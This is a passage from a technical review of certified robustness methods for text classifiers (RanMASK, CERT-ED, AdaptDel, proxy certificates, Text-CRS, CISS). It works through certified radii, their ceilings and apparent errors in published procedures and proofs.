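Zeng and colleagues tested RanMASK on 1,000 texts from AG-News and 1,000 from SST2, a set of single sentences labelled for sentiment. The base classifier was RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT. Besides the median certified radius they report a median certified rate, for which they divide each text's radius by that text's own length before taking the median. Their headline result is a median of five words, or 11.4% of the text, on AG-News with 90% of the words hidden. Some of their other medians, however, are higher than the ceiling allows. In the table, the last column comes from the rerun of RanMASK that Huang and colleagues carried out for *CERT-ED*:

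| Masking rate, AG-News | Accuracy | Published median radius | Published median rate | Highest possible radius, 40 words | Median radius in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 2.6% | 0 | |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 5.0% | 1 | |
| 75% | 93.9% | 3 | 7.0% | 2 | |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 7.5% | 3 | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 11.4% | 6 | 4 |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 | 11.8% | 11 | 4 |

The first three rows can't be right. At 40% masking, each word is visible in 60% of the copies, so one changed word could change 60% of the votes, and no classifier can be certified against that. Replacing β by *p* doesn't help, because *p*(1 − Δ) is then at most 0.4. Differences in text length don't explain the published values either, because every AG-News test text has more than ten words, and at those lengths rounding never raises the ceiling to the published value in any of the three rows.

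The printed procedure may explain this. It starts at *d* = 0, raises *d* by one until the test fails, and returns the value that failed. The certified radius is the value before that, so if the experiments followed this procedure, every published radius is one too high.

The SST2 results fit this reading. At masking rates of 20%, 30% and 40%, the ceiling is 0, yet Zeng and colleagues report a median radius of 1 and a median rate of 5.26%, or one word in 19, at all three. We would expect these medians if every correctly labelled sentence received a radius of exactly 1 regardless of the votes, and the typical sentence had 19 words.

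The rerun by Huang and colleagues fits this too, with medians of 2, 4 and 4 at the three highest masking rates, where the original has 3, 5 and 5. Both studies used RoBERTa, 1,000 copies to choose the label and the same confidence level. To find the radius, Zeng and colleagues drew 5,000 further copies per text, while Huang and colleagues drew 4,000 and ran the whole test set of 7,600 texts. A poorer base classifier can't be the reason for the smaller radii, because the rerun's accuracy was higher at all three rates (93.9%, 92.4% and 88.9%). Huang and colleagues allowed up to 200 passes through the training data, where the original allowed 20.

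Huang and colleagues split texts at spaces and get an average of 37.8 words, while Zeng and colleagues report about 43 for the same dataset, so the two teams probably divided texts into words differently. That could matter, because with four words visible and β = 1, a radius of 5 requires 90.2% of the vote for a 43-word text and 94.6% for a 38-word text. If the rerun also used β = 1 where the original used *p*, that would lower its medians further. Either difference might reduce the median by a word at some masking rates. But neither can explain medians that no classifier could reach, whereas a miscount by one explains both those medians and the constant gap.

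So the better figure for AG-News at 90% masking is probably four words, or about a tenth of a typical text. Accuracy at that masking rate was about five points lower than at 40% masking in the original experiment, and 2.4 points lower than an ordinary RoBERTa's in the rerun.

On SST2, the largest published median radius is two words, at masking rates of 70% and 80%. Accuracy at those rates was 83.3% and 81.4%, nine to eleven points below the 92.4% at rates of 20% and 30%, because the few words that carry the sentiment are usually among the hidden ones. At 90% masking, the classifier was right 49.6% of the time, no better than guessing between the two labels. If the miscount affects these figures too, the nine-to-eleven-point drop in accuracy yields a median radius of one word.

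### When a count informs and when a share does

The rerun also covered longer texts, and the choice between a count and a share reverses some of the comparisons. These are the medians at 90% masking, with the share worked out from each dataset's average length:

| Dataset | What the classifier decides | Average words | Median radius | Share of average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | topic of a news item | 37.8 | 4 | 10.6% |
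| Spam-assassin | spam or legitimate email | 228.2 | 6 | 2.6% |
| IMDB | praise or complaint in a film review | 231.2 | 2 | 0.9% |
| LUN | reliable or unreliable news | 269.9 | 6 | 2.2% |
| SatNews | satirical or genuine news | 384.8 | 4 | 1.0% |

The spam filter is more robust than the topic classifier when robustness is counted in words, but about four times less robust when it is measured as a share of the text. Which measure matters depends on how the evidence for a label is spread through a text.

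Zeng and colleagues make an observation that helps here. In news items, the number of words that point to the topic generally grows with length, while in sentiment data the number of words that carry the opinion hardly grows at all. If a long article contains 40 words about football, an attacker who wants to disguise its topic has a lot of rewriting to do, and a guarantee against six changes covers only a small part of it. A share describes that situation well. If a long review states its verdict in two or three words, the other 220 don't make the attacker's job any harder. There the count is the informative number, and 0.9% would make the guarantee on IMDB sound weaker than it is. (How few words it takes to reverse a review's meaning is a separate matter, which comes later.)

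A count is also easier to compare with a particular attack. If someone changes four words of the review, a radius of 6 covers the change and a radius of 2 doesn't, whatever the length of the text. To use the share, you first have to convert it back into a count.

The ceiling, which is 6 at 90% masking and 3 at 80%, complicates both readings. At least half of the Spam-assassin and LUN texts reach it at both rates, so these medians mostly reflect how many words Huang and colleagues chose to mask. At 95% masking the medians rise to 11 and 10, with accuracy still around 96%. The medians for IMDB and SatNews stay below the ceiling at all three rates, so they do depend on how strongly the base classifier's votes favor one label. Readers need the masking rate to tell whether a median radius of 6 is at the ceiling.

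A certified share measured on short texts also can't safely be applied to long ones. The published figure of 11.4% would be 26 words of the 230-word review, but the same masking rate can certify at most six. RanMASK hides a fixed proportion of each text, which sets a fixed ceiling on the number of words it can certify, so the certified share shrinks as texts get longer.

It would be the other way round if the method showed a fixed number of words. With *k* words visible in a long text, a share *s* of changed words leaves about (1 − *s*)^*k* of the copies untouched, and this has to exceed one half. For four visible words the limit is a share of nearly 16%, at any length: 6 words of the news item, or 36 of the review. The catch is that the base classifier would have to judge a 230-word review from four words. (AdaptDel, which the next section covers, varies its deletion rate with the length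 of the text.)

Zeng and colleagues certify five words in 43, or 11.6%, while Levine and Feizi certify 8 pixels in 784, or 1.0%. The same arithmetic shows that this difference comes almost entirely from how many words or pixels the base classifier sees in each copy, though Zeng and colleagues credit it to the tighter bound that β provides. Levine and Feizi's copies showed 45 pixels each, and with that many visible, even a unanimous vote can certify no more than 11 pixels, or 1.4% of the image. RanMASK's copies of a 43-word text show four words, which allows up to 14%.

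## CERT-ED and AdaptDel: a count of insertions, deletions and substitutions

If someone puts "Yesterday" in front of the 40-word news item, none of the certificates described so far covers the result, because SAFER, WordDP and RanMASK all make random copies as long as the text they start from. RanMASK's copies of the news item have 40 positions, most of them blank, and its copies of the version with "Yesterday" have 41. The two texts can't have any copies in common, so the overlap on which the proof depends is zero. The classifier may well give both texts the same label, but this method can't prove that it does.

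If the attacker also deletes the last word, the text is 40 words long again, but each remaining original word has shifted one place, so these two edits can produce a Hamming distance of 40.

RS-Del, which Huang and colleagues built in 2023 to detect malware, avoids the problem by deleting elements instead of blanking them. It deletes each element independently with the same probability, called the deletion rate, and joins the remaining elements in their original order, so the copy has no gaps to show how long the original was. Huang and colleagues compared RS-Del with a malware detector they built using Levine and Feizi's method of blanking elements. At equal deletion and blanking rates, RS-Del had higher certified accuracy at every radius, even though its certificate also covers insertions and deletions, which the other detector's does not.

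The proof in RS-Del handled only two labels, malicious and benign. In *CERT-ED* (2024), Huang and colleagues extended it to any number of labels and applied the method to words.

### Copies that two texts have in common

The proof compares two texts through their longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. For "I really like the movie" and "I truly like the movie", that subsequence is "I like the movie".

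At a deletion rate of 90%, "really" drops out of 90% of the first text's copies, and "truly" out of 90% of the second's. These copies contain only words from the four that the texts share. If "the" is the only other word deleted, both texts become "I like movie", and the base classifier has to give this string the same label whichever text it came from. These copies therefore match one to one, with equal probabilities, so an attacker can influence only the other 10%.

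"Honestly I really like the movie" keeps all five original words. "Honestly" is missing from 90% of the copies, and among those, every possible string is exactly as common as it is among the copies of the original text.

In general, suppose the certified text gives some label a share *v* of the vote. Another text has *a* words that the certified text lacks, and it lacks *b* words that the certified text has. A substitution adds one to both counts. If pdel is the deletion rate, the label's share *w* on the other text satisfies

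pdel^(*a* − *b*) × (*v* − 1 + pdel^*b*) ≤ *w* ≤ pdel^(*a* − *b*) × *v* + 1 − pdel^*a*.

The lower limit comes from assuming that none of the copies without a match receive the label, and the upper limit from assuming that all of them do. The factor in front corrects for the difference in length, because a longer text has more words to delete and is therefore less likely to produce a given string.

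### The radius for all three kinds of edit

A certificate needs the winner's lowest possible share to stay above the runner-up's highest possible share, for every mixture of up to *r* edits. Huang and colleagues prove that the worst mixture consists entirely of substitutions. Each one takes a word away from the shared part and also brings in a foreign word, so the winner can lose 1 − pdel^*r* of the vote while the runner-up gains as much. The certified radius is therefore

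*r* = ⌊log_pdel((2 + μ′ − μ)/2)⌋.

Here μ is the lower confidence bound on the winner's share, μ′ is the upper confidence bound on the runner-up's share, the base of the logarithm is the deletion rate, and the brackets mean rounding down.

With a deletion rate of 0.9, a lower bound of 0.95 on the winner's vote and an upper bound of 0.05 on the runner-up's, the fraction is 0.55. Its logarithm to base 0.9 is 5.67, which rounds down to a radius of 5. After five substitutions, the winner still has at least 54.0% of the vote and the runner-up at most 46.0%. A sixth could leave the winner with 48.1% and the runner-up with 51.9%.

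The runner-up's share matters when there are more than two labels. If the winning label for the news item has 48% of the vote and no other label has more than 20%, the formula gives a radius of 1. RanMASK's condition, which requires the winner to keep more than half the vote, would give no certificate.

Substitutions are the worst case, so the formula is the same for an attacker who may only substitute. Covering insertions and deletions too does not reduce the radius, provided that the base classifier handles shortened texts as well as it handles texts with blanks. The maximum radius is also the same as RanMASK's. At a deletion rate of 90%, no vote can certify more than 6 edits.

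Other changes to a text can be counted in the same unit. A misspelt word is one substitution. Moving a word counts as two edits, a deletion and an insertion. Splitting "wonderful" into "won derful" also counts as two, because Huang and colleagues separate words at spaces. Adding an eight-word sentence at the end counts as eight, which already exceeds the ceiling.

### Six words added or 21 removed

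The radius changes if the attacker cannot substitute words. With the same votes and deletion rate, it is 6 if the attacker can only insert words and 21 if the attacker can only delete them.

| How the other text differs from the certified one | Attacker's operations in *CERT-ED* | Formula before rounding down | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mixture of edits | insertion, deletion, substitution | log_pdel((2 + μ′ − μ)/2) | 5 |
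| Words replaced | substitution | log_pdel((2 + μ′ − μ)/2) | 5 |
| Words added and words missing | insertion, deletion | log_pdel(1/(1 + μ − μ′)) | 6 |
| Words added only | deletion | log_pdel(1/(1 + μ − μ′)) | 6 |
| Words missing only | insertion | log_pdel(1 + μ′ − μ) | 21 |

The second column looks reversed because Huang and colleagues count the edits that turn the other text into the certified one. They consider a classifier that receives a message that an attacker may already have altered. The certified text is the message as received, and the other text is the unknown original. If the attacker deleted words, the original was longer than the received message, so the radius for deletions is 6. The radius for insertions is 21 because the original was shorter.

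Someone who certifies a clean text in advance has to swap the table's limits for insertions and deletions. The certificate then covers an attacker who adds up to 6 words to that text or removes up to 21. The direction makes no difference for unrestricted edits, because a deletion can undo an insertion, and vice versa, and a substitution can undo another substitution.

The certificate covers many more missing words than added ones because removing words introduces no new text. If 21 words of the news item are missing, every copy of the shorter text is one that the full text could also have produced. Such copies make up 10.9% of the full text's copies. The runner-up has at most 5% of the full vote, so even if all of it falls within these copies, the winner holds the other 5.9 points and wins there by 54% to 46%. With 22 words missing, the share of such copies falls to 9.8% and the runner-up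 could be ahead. By contrast, if six words are added, at least one of them survives in 47% of the copies, and the base classifier could label all of those copies differently.

The radius of 21 seems well suited to spam filters, since spammers pad their messages with harmless words, but the certificate is computed from the padded message, so that message must get the 95% vote. Padding that confuses the base classifier lowers the vote and the radius. Huang and colleagues report a successful case, with the radius calculated for unrestricted edits. An attack called Clare got a spam message past an undefended classifier by inserting two words. CERT-ED labelled the altered message as spam with a radius of 3, so the certificate also covers the original, which is two deletions away.

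### Medians that follow the deletion rate

Huang and colleagues tested CERT-ED on the same five datasets as their rerun of RanMASK, and at more deletion rates. Each cell below gives the median certified radius, with accuracy on unaltered texts in brackets:

| Dataset | Accuracy of ordinary RoBERTa | 80% deleted | 90% deleted | 95% deleted | 99% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 94.8% | 2 (93.3%) | 3 (91.7%) | 3 (87.8%) | 0 (25.1%) |
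| IMDB | 93.5% | 1 (89.6%) | 2 (88.3%) | 3 (85.6%) | 6 (68.0%) |
| Spam-assassin | 98.0% | 3 (97.8%) | 6 (97.8%) | 10 (97.8%) | 25 (84.2%) |
| LUN | 99.2% | 3 (98.9%) | 6 (98.3%) | 10 (96.1%) | 19 (86.9%) |
| SatNews | 94.2% | 2 (95.6%) | 5 (93.2%) | 8 (92.1%) | 16 (85.8%) |
| *Highest possible radius* | | *3* | *6* | *13* | *68* |

On Spam-assassin and LUN, the median radii at 80% and 90% deletion are the highest the formula allows. The same is true for all five datasets at lower rates, where every median is 0 at 50% deletion and 1 at 60% and 70%. The spam filter's median rises from 3 to 10 between 80% and 95% deletion while its accuracy stays at 97.81%, so the median of 3 reflects the choice of noise level.

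A larger radius also doesn't mean that the classifier is surer of its answer. With two labels, the formula also gives the vote needed for a given radius. A radius of 3 at 80% deletion requires at least 98.8% of the vote, and at least half of the spam filter's test messages reached that share. At 99% deletion, the median radius of 25 corresponds to a vote of only about 72%. The radius grew despite the closer vote because each edit affects 1% of the copies instead of 20%.

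At a 99% deletion rate, accuracy drops sharply on every dataset. Even on SatNews, where the drop relative to the score at 80% is smallest, accuracy falls by almost ten points. On AG-News, two thirds of the copies of a 40-word text are empty at that rate. The base classifier has to give all empty copies the same label, so that label wins the vote for nearly every news item, and with four topics the accuracy is 25%. This smoothed classifier hardly responds to its input, so it would be extremely robust, and its median certified radius is 0 only because misclassified texts count as 0.

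At 95% deletion, 13% of the copies of the news item are already empty. Any label other than the one for an empty text can then get at most 87% of the vote, which lowers the largest radius it can have from 13 edits to 9. RanMASK always shows two words at that rate, which is probably part of why it does better on AG-News, with a median of 4 compared with CERT-ED's 3 at both 90% and 95%. Huang and colleagues point out that blanks also have the advantage of preserving the positions of the remaining words.

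The blanks that RanMASK leaves seem to reduce accuracy in long texts. With 95% of the words hidden, its accuracy on IMDB fell to 50.0%, no better than guessing, while CERT-ED's was 85.6% with the same share deleted. At 90%, the two methods have equal median certified radii on IMDB, Spam-assassin and LUN, although CERT-ED's radius also covers insertions and deletions. CERT-ED is also about three times as fast, because its base classifier processes copies with only a tenth of the words.

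### AdaptDel: a deletion rate that depends on length

CERT-ED deletes the same share of a short email as of a long one, so both have the same ceiling. But a long email can usually lose a larger share of its words before its label becomes unclear. In *AdaptDel* (2025), Huang and colleagues therefore let the deletion rate rise with the length of the text. In their experiments the rate is

max(*p*ₘᵢₙ, 1 − *k*/length),

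where *p*ₘᵢₙ is a minimum rate and *k* is the average number of words that survive in a long text. They choose *k* so that a text of average length gets the minimum rate. On IMDB, with a minimum of 90%, *k* is 23. A review of up to 230 words then loses 90% of its words, as it would with CERT-ED. A 460-word review loses 95%, and a 920-word review 97.5%. The ceiling for these long reviews rises roughly in step, to about 13 and 27 edits, or 3% of the text.

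This change complicates the proof because the matching copies of two texts no longer differ in probability by a fixed factor, as they did with one rate for all texts. An attacker who adds five words to the 460-word review also raises its deletion rate from 95% to 95.05%. The higher rate makes copies with many surviving words rarer relative to copies with few, by about 1.1% for each extra surviving word. We can't tell from the vote share whether the winner's votes come mainly from long copies or short ones, so the proof has to assume the less favorable case.

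Huang and colleagues treat this as a knapsack problem, the task of filling a quota with items of different weight and value. The quota is the part of the winner's vote that must lie among the matching copies. The proof fills it first with the copies that lose the most probability under the new rate, then with the next group, and so on until it is full. The winner's remaining vote is a safe lower limit. A similar calculation gives an upper limit for the runner-up.

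These limits depend only on the vote, the lengths of the two texts and the number of words they share. To check a radius of 5, the certifier therefore only has to consider the 21 ways to divide five edits among insertions, deletions and substitutions, rather than every text five edits away. If the deletion rate depended on the words themselves, the limits would still hold, but the certifier would have to consider every neighbouring text separately.

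Like RanMASK's, the published procedure wrongly returns the first radius that fails the test, but the experiments don't seem to have followed it. With a minimum rate of 50%, IMDB reviews of below-average length can't be certified for even one edit, and the mean radius was 0.34. The published procedure would have given every correctly labelled review a radius of at least 1, so the mean would have been above 0.9.

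A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for the number of words to keep in each group that gives the largest radius a fixed share of training texts can reach. That share is 75% for most datasets. An edit can move a text into the next group, where the deletion rate may be quite different, but the proof allows for this because it uses the edited text's own rate.

The next table compares the methods by mean certified radius, with accuracy in brackets. Yelp is a set of customer reviews that the classifier sorts into five star ratings. (Two of the dataset names in the published comparison are evidently wrong, and the accuracies show which datasets are meant.)

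| Dataset | CERT-ED, 90% | AdaptDel, at least 90% | AdaptDel, at least 95% | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.75 (58.6%) | 0.99 (57.0%) | 1.41 (48.4%) | 0.77 (56.2%) |
| IMDB | 2.35 (88.3%) | 2.86 (88.0%) | 4.26 (85.3%) | 2.77 (88.1%) |
| Spam-assassin | 5.03 (97.8%) | 6.25 (97.7%) | 11.58 (97.7%) | 12.35 (96.9%) |
| LUN | 4.94 (98.2%) | 5.65 (97.9%) | 9.64 (96.2%) | 10.69 (95.1%) |

Comparing the second and third columns is the fairest way to see the effect of adapting to length. The mean radius grows by 14% to 32%, while accuracy falls by 1.6 points on Yelp and by 0.3 points or less elsewhere. As the design suggests, the gains come from the longest texts. On IMDB and Yelp, Huang and colleagues found clear improvements in the longest quarter of the test texts and mixed results in the shorter ones. On Spam-assassin and LUN, both versions did much better on long texts. AdaptDel+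 also improved results on short emails but did worse than the other methods on the shortest quarter of LUN.

The abstract of *AdaptDel* reports a certified set up to 30 orders of magnitude larger than before. This compares AdaptDel+, which often deletes far more than 90% of a text, with CERT-ED at 90% deletion. Against CERT-ED at 95%, the median gain on Spam-assassin and LUN is between five and six orders of magnitude, which is about how much one more edit multiplies the number of covered texts. Most of the reported gain was therefore already available by raising CERT-ED's fixed deletion rate.

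### Proxy certificates: a guarantee for the average text

All these methods need thousands of runs of the base classifier for each text. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce the cost with a proxy certificate, a cheap test that stands in for the full one. They tried it with CERT-ED on AG-News. To set it up for a given radius, a developer proceeds as follows:

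1. Collect a few hundred texts of the kind the classifier will receive. They need no labels. Run the full certificate on each.
2. Make one random copy of each text and record the base classifier's score for the predicted label.
3. Choose a threshold so high that the copies of texts without a certificate seldom exceed it. "Seldom" means less often than the final target, usually 5%, to leave room for what an attacker could do.

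For a new text, the proxy uses a single copy, and the prediction passes if the score exceeds the threshold. The prediction still comes from a vote over 50 copies, so the total in the standard set-up is 51 runs instead of 2,000.

The drawback is a weaker guarantee. If an attacker alters future texts within the radius, on average at most 5% of them will have a changed prediction and still pass the proxy's check. This 5% is a share of texts, whereas the 5% in CERT-ED's certificates is the chance of an unlucky draw of copies for any one text. The proxy's guarantee can hold even if an attacker can easily change the prediction for a particular text and that text passes the check nearly every time, as long as such texts are rare.

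The results on AG-News show how much this can matter. The second column gives the share of texts that CERT-ED certifies, whether or not the label is correct:

| Radius | Certified by CERT-ED | Approved by the proxy | Approved without a certificate | As a share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5% | 100.0% | 1.5% | 2% |
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% | 4.5% | 6% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 45.2% | 4.1% | 9% |
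| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% | 3.7% | 15% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 10.3% | 3.7% | 36% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% | 3.3% | 73% |

The fourth column gives the risk that Zargarbashi and colleagues report, interpreted here the way their calibration counts it. It stays below 5% throughout, as promised. The last column is more relevant to a user deciding how far to trust an approval. At radius 5, nearly three quarters of the approved texts have no certificate from CERT-ED, though some of them may still be robust. The guarantee would hold even if every approval at this radius were wrong, because the proxy approves only 4.5% of texts.

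An average can also hide differences between kinds of input. In a test on small photographs, about 12% of the approvals for cats and deer lacked a certificate, compared with 4% for ships. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't extend to single inputs or classes, and that it assumes the texts, before any attack, resemble those used to set the threshold. They suggest uses that can tolerate a known error rate, such as auditing large datasets. The proxy can also be a first filter, with the full certificate run only on texts it rejects, but the combined guarantee still holds only on average.

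Zargarbashi and colleagues' guarantee has a further problem for text. They state it for inserted words, but it appears to cover an attacker who deletes up to *r* words from the original, not one who inserts them. It relies on a formula by which each inserted word multiplies the proxy's chance of approval by at most 1/pdel, which is correct only for deleted words. Suppose a proxy approves only copies that contain the word "goal", and the original text doesn't contain it. The chance of approval is zero, and by the formula it stays zero whatever the attacker inserts. But if the attacker inserts "goal", the word survives in 10% of copies at a deletion rate of 90%, and the proxy approves those. With the correct formula for insertions, this calibration from single copies couldn't reach a 5% target at that deletion rate, even for one inserted word.

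## Text-CRS: distances between word embeddings and between word positions

CERT-ED counts every substitution as one edit, whether "excellent" or "refrigerator" replaces "good". In Text-CRS, published by Zhang and colleagues in 2023, a close synonym uses up less of the radius than a distant one. Text-CRS has separate smoothed classifiers for synonym swaps, reordering, insertions and deletions, each with its own noise and radius.

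In the table, μ is again the lower bound on the winner's vote share, and μ′ is the upper bound on the runner-up's. The last column gives each formula's result for a 90% to 10% vote, at the strongest noise Zhang and colleagues used with BERT.

| Edit | Random change to each copy | What the radius measures | Formula | Radius at 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym swaps | swap words for synonyms, close ones more often | sum of synonym ranks | max{ln(μ/μ′)/(2ε), −ln(1 − μ + μ′)/ε} | 80 |
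| Reordering | shuffle words within groups of 2λ | sum of position shifts | λ(μ − μ′) | 102 |
| Insertion | shuffle all words, add Gaussian noise to their embeddings | straight-line distance between embeddings | (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(μ) − Φ⁻¹(μ′)) | 1.9 |
| Deletion | shuffle all words, blank each with probability *p* | number of deleted words | largest *d* for which C(*z*, *d*) ≤ μ/μ′ | 0 |

Here σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, and Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the bell curve. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, for example, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. (The *z* in the last row needs more explanation, which comes with the deletion radius below.)

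### Eighty steps of synonym rank

Text-CRS ranks each word's synonyms by embedding similarity. In Zhang and colleagues' example for "good", "excellent" has rank 1 and "admirable" has rank 4. SAFER would draw both words equally often when making its random copies. Text-CRS draws a word of rank *a* with a probability proportional to *e*^(−ε*a*), so it draws "excellent" more often than "admirable".

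Zhang and colleagues set the size of the synonym list to 50, 100 or 250, and the parameter ε to 5 divided by that size. With 250 synonyms, ε is 0.02, and the noise is so heavy that a word with a full list stays unchanged in only about 2% of the copies.

To find the size of an attack, we add up the ranks of all the replacements. With ε = 0.02 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the first expression in the formula gives 25 × ln 9, or about 55, and the second gives −50 × ln 0.2, or about 80. Either is a valid bound, so the certificate uses the larger one. (The first can be larger when the rest of the vote is spread over several labels. At 40% to 10%, the two expressions give 34 and 17.) An attacker can use up 80 steps in very different ways:

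| Edit | Words changed | Total rank | Within the radius? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word becomes its 80th-closest synonym | 1 | 80 | yes |
| Ten words become their 8th-closest synonyms | 10 | 80 | yes |
| Every word of the 40-word news item becomes its 2nd-closest synonym | 40 | 80 | yes |
| Eighty words of the film review become their closest synonyms | 80 | 80 | yes |
| Twenty-one words become their 4th-closest synonyms | 21 | 84 | no |

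Zhang and colleagues explain a radius of 200 in the same way. In a 50-word text, it lets every word become any of its four closest synonyms, because 50 × 4 = 200. It would also let a single word become its 200th-closest synonym, which is unlikely to be a synonym in the ordinary sense.

A radius of 200 also requires a nearly unanimous vote. At ε = 0.02 and with two labels, the winner needs about 99.1% of the vote. At the two weaker noise levels, even a unanimous vote can't certify a radius of 200. Zhang and colleagues use 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, so the lower bound on the winner's share is 99.993% even if every copy agrees. That caps the radius at 88 for lists of 50 synonyms, 177 for lists of 100 and 444 for lists of 250.

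The proof seems to have a gap, though. It assumes that copies of the edited text still draw their noise from the original word's list, with the starting point shifted by the rank of the swap. But if "good" has been changed to "excellent", the classifier receives only "excellent" and uses that word's list, which has different words in a different order. Suppose some word is 1st on one list and 40th on the other. At ε = 0.02, its probability differs between the two by a factor of about 2.2, while the proof allows a factor of only 1.02 for a swap of rank 1. SAFER avoids the problem by measuring how much the two words' own lists overlap. So for ordinary synonym lists, the formula gives the 80 steps, but the published proof doesn't establish them.

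### Position shifts

The radius for reordering is measured by adding up how many places each word moves. Swapping two neighbouring words gives a total of 2. Moving the last word of the 40-word news item to the front gives 78, because that word moves 39 places and each of the other 39 words moves one.

Text-CRS pads shorter texts and cuts the end off longer ones to fit a fixed number of slots, *n*. Zhang and colleagues describe their three noise levels as shuffling within groups of *n*/4, *n*/2 and *n* slots. Their published code, *TextCRS*, sets these group sizes to 64, 128 and 256, so *n* is 256. Since λ is half the group size, the radius can't exceed 32, 64 or 128 at the three levels. A radius of 100, the paper's example, needs the strongest noise and a lead of at least 78 points.

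At the strongest noise, the radius is unnecessary. The classifier shuffles all 256 slots before processing the text, so the original order has no effect on the copies. "The film is good, not bad" and "The film is bad, not good" contain the same words, so they produce the same copies with the same probabilities and must get the same label. The same is true of any reordering, regardless of how far the words move or how narrow the vote is, provided the deployed classifier doesn't abstain.

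The radius would be useful with the weaker noise, but the proof for that case is doubtful. It treats each word's position as a number that can increase or decrease independently of the others, but in a shuffle a word can only move to a position that another word has left.

A user could choose the full shuffle. On IMDB, BERT labelled 92.0% of unaltered reviews correctly with it, compared with 91.5% for an ordinary BERT. This result reflects the task as well as the method, because sentiment in film reviews, at least in this dataset, evidently depends very little on word order.

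### Why an embedding distance has no fixed number of words

An inserted word pushes every later word along by one slot, which would look like a change to all of those slots. Zhang and colleagues therefore split an insertion into two steps. First, the new word overwrites whatever is in the last slot, and the embedding radius has to cover this change. Then the slots are rearranged to put the new word where the attacker wants it.

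If the text fills all the slots, the size of an insertion is the distance between the new word and the last word of the text. If the text is shorter, the last slot holds padding, whose embedding is all zeros, so the size is the length of the new word's own vector. In the invented embeddings from the first section, "really" is (0.7, 0.2) and "truly" is (0.6, 0.3). Inserting "truly" next to "really" in a short text therefore counts as 0.67, the distance from "truly" to the padding, even though the two words are only 0.14 apart.

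When several words change, the total distance is the square root of the sum of the squared distances for each word. A radius of 2 therefore covers one word changed by a distance of 2, four changed by 1, or sixteen changed by 0.5, but not even one changed by 2.1. The number of changed words the radius covers depends on which words the attacker picks, so nobody can state it in advance.

To show what their radii mean in practice, Zhang and colleagues measured how far 65,713 words are from their nearest neighbours. With BERT's embeddings, they say, a radius of 2 withstands about 53% of random insertions from the five closest words and about 11% from the fifty closest. With GloVe embeddings, a radius of 0.2 withstands about 7% from the three closest. But these distances measure how far a substitution moves the embedding, and for an insertion into a short text the relevant distance is from the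 inserted word to the padding, which they don't report.

The radii of 2 and 0.2 are also on different scales. Suppose a developer multiplies every number in an embedding table by ten, makes the noise ten times as strong, and has the network divide its input by ten. The classifier gives the same answers and the certificate covers the same texts, but the radius is ten times as large.

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) found something similar in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*. Their method, CISS, passes a text through a small encoder network, adds Gaussian noise to the resulting numbers, and feeds them to BERT. They trained it on Yelp reviews with noise of standard deviation 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. For a given vote, the radius is eight times as large with noise of 4 as with noise of 0.5. Yet certified accuracy stayed between 90.1% and 90.5%, because the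 encoder adjusted its scale to the noise during training.

### CISS and RSMI: getting from a distance back to texts

In CISS, Zhao and colleagues calculate both the radius *R* that the vote supports and R̂, an upper limit on how far any permitted set of synonym swaps can move the encoder's output. The text is certified if R̂ is no larger than *R*.

They find R̂ with the interval method that Jia and colleagues used for synonym lists. Suppose the encoder produces only two numbers for a text. The first is 2.0, and swaps can move it between 1.8 and 2.3, so it changes by at most 0.3. If the second changes by at most 0.4, R̂ is the square root of 0.3² + 0.4², which is 0.5. A text with *R* = 0.6 passes and one with *R* = 0.4 fails. The intervals stay reasonably narrow because they pass only through the small encoder, not through BERT.

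The result is a yes or no about a definite set of texts. Like SAFER's, the certificate covers every combination of listed swaps, with no limit on their number. Zhao and colleagues used the lists from Jia and colleagues, without the language-model filter:

| Method | Certified accuracy, Yelp | Certified accuracy, IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Interval method with a CNN | 83.81% | 68.60% |
| SAFER with BERT | 80.63% | 69.20% |
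| CISS with BERT | 90.58% | 76.45% |

An attack using the same lists reduced CISS's accuracy on IMDB to 78.29%, so at most two reviews in a hundred might be robust but lack a certificate.

SAFER's 69.20% is well below the 87.35% of IMDB reviews that Ye and colleagues certified with BERT and their own synonym lists. The lists may not explain all of the 18-point drop, because Zhao and colleagues also trained the model themselves and required 99.9% confidence instead of 99%. But the drop suggests that certified accuracy over synonym lists can depend heavily on whose lists are used.

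In *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023) present RSMI, which adds noise to the outputs of several network layers and masks the words that most affect the prediction. They derive a radius around the input's embeddings but don't calculate how far a word swap moves those embeddings, so they don't show which texts the radius covers. They acknowledge that an altered text may lie outside it. Instead, they test RSMI against attacks, with strong results. On IMDB, the TextFooler attack left an ordinary RoBERTa with 0.5% accuracy and RSMI with 73.4%.

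Moon and colleagues also found that the distance between an original text and its attacked version depends on the layer at which it is measured. In ordinary BERT and RoBERTa models, this distance stayed about constant through the first eight of twelve layers and then rose steeply. A radius of 2 would therefore be a different guarantee at layer 3 than at layer 11, even for the same model and text.

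### Converting the radii into deleted words

In an appendix to *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues concluded that the Text-CRS certificates cover no arbitrary deletions or insertions for any text of more than two words. They left Text-CRS out of their experiments for that reason.

The trouble comes from the position shifts. Text-CRS treats a deletion as a blank that moves to the end of the text, and its theorem requires both the number of blanks and the total shift to stay within their radii. Suppose a text fills all *n* slots and the attacker deletes the first word:

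1. The other *n* − 1 words each move forward one slot, for a total shift of *n* − 1.
2. The blank moves from the first slot to the last, which adds another *n* − 1.
3. The total is 2(*n* − 1), but the radius for shifts is at most *n*, even if the vote is unanimous.

For a 40-word text in 40 slots, that is 78, while the limit is 40. In general, deleting the first *r* words gives a distance of 2*r*(*n* − *r*) when *r* is at most half of *n*.

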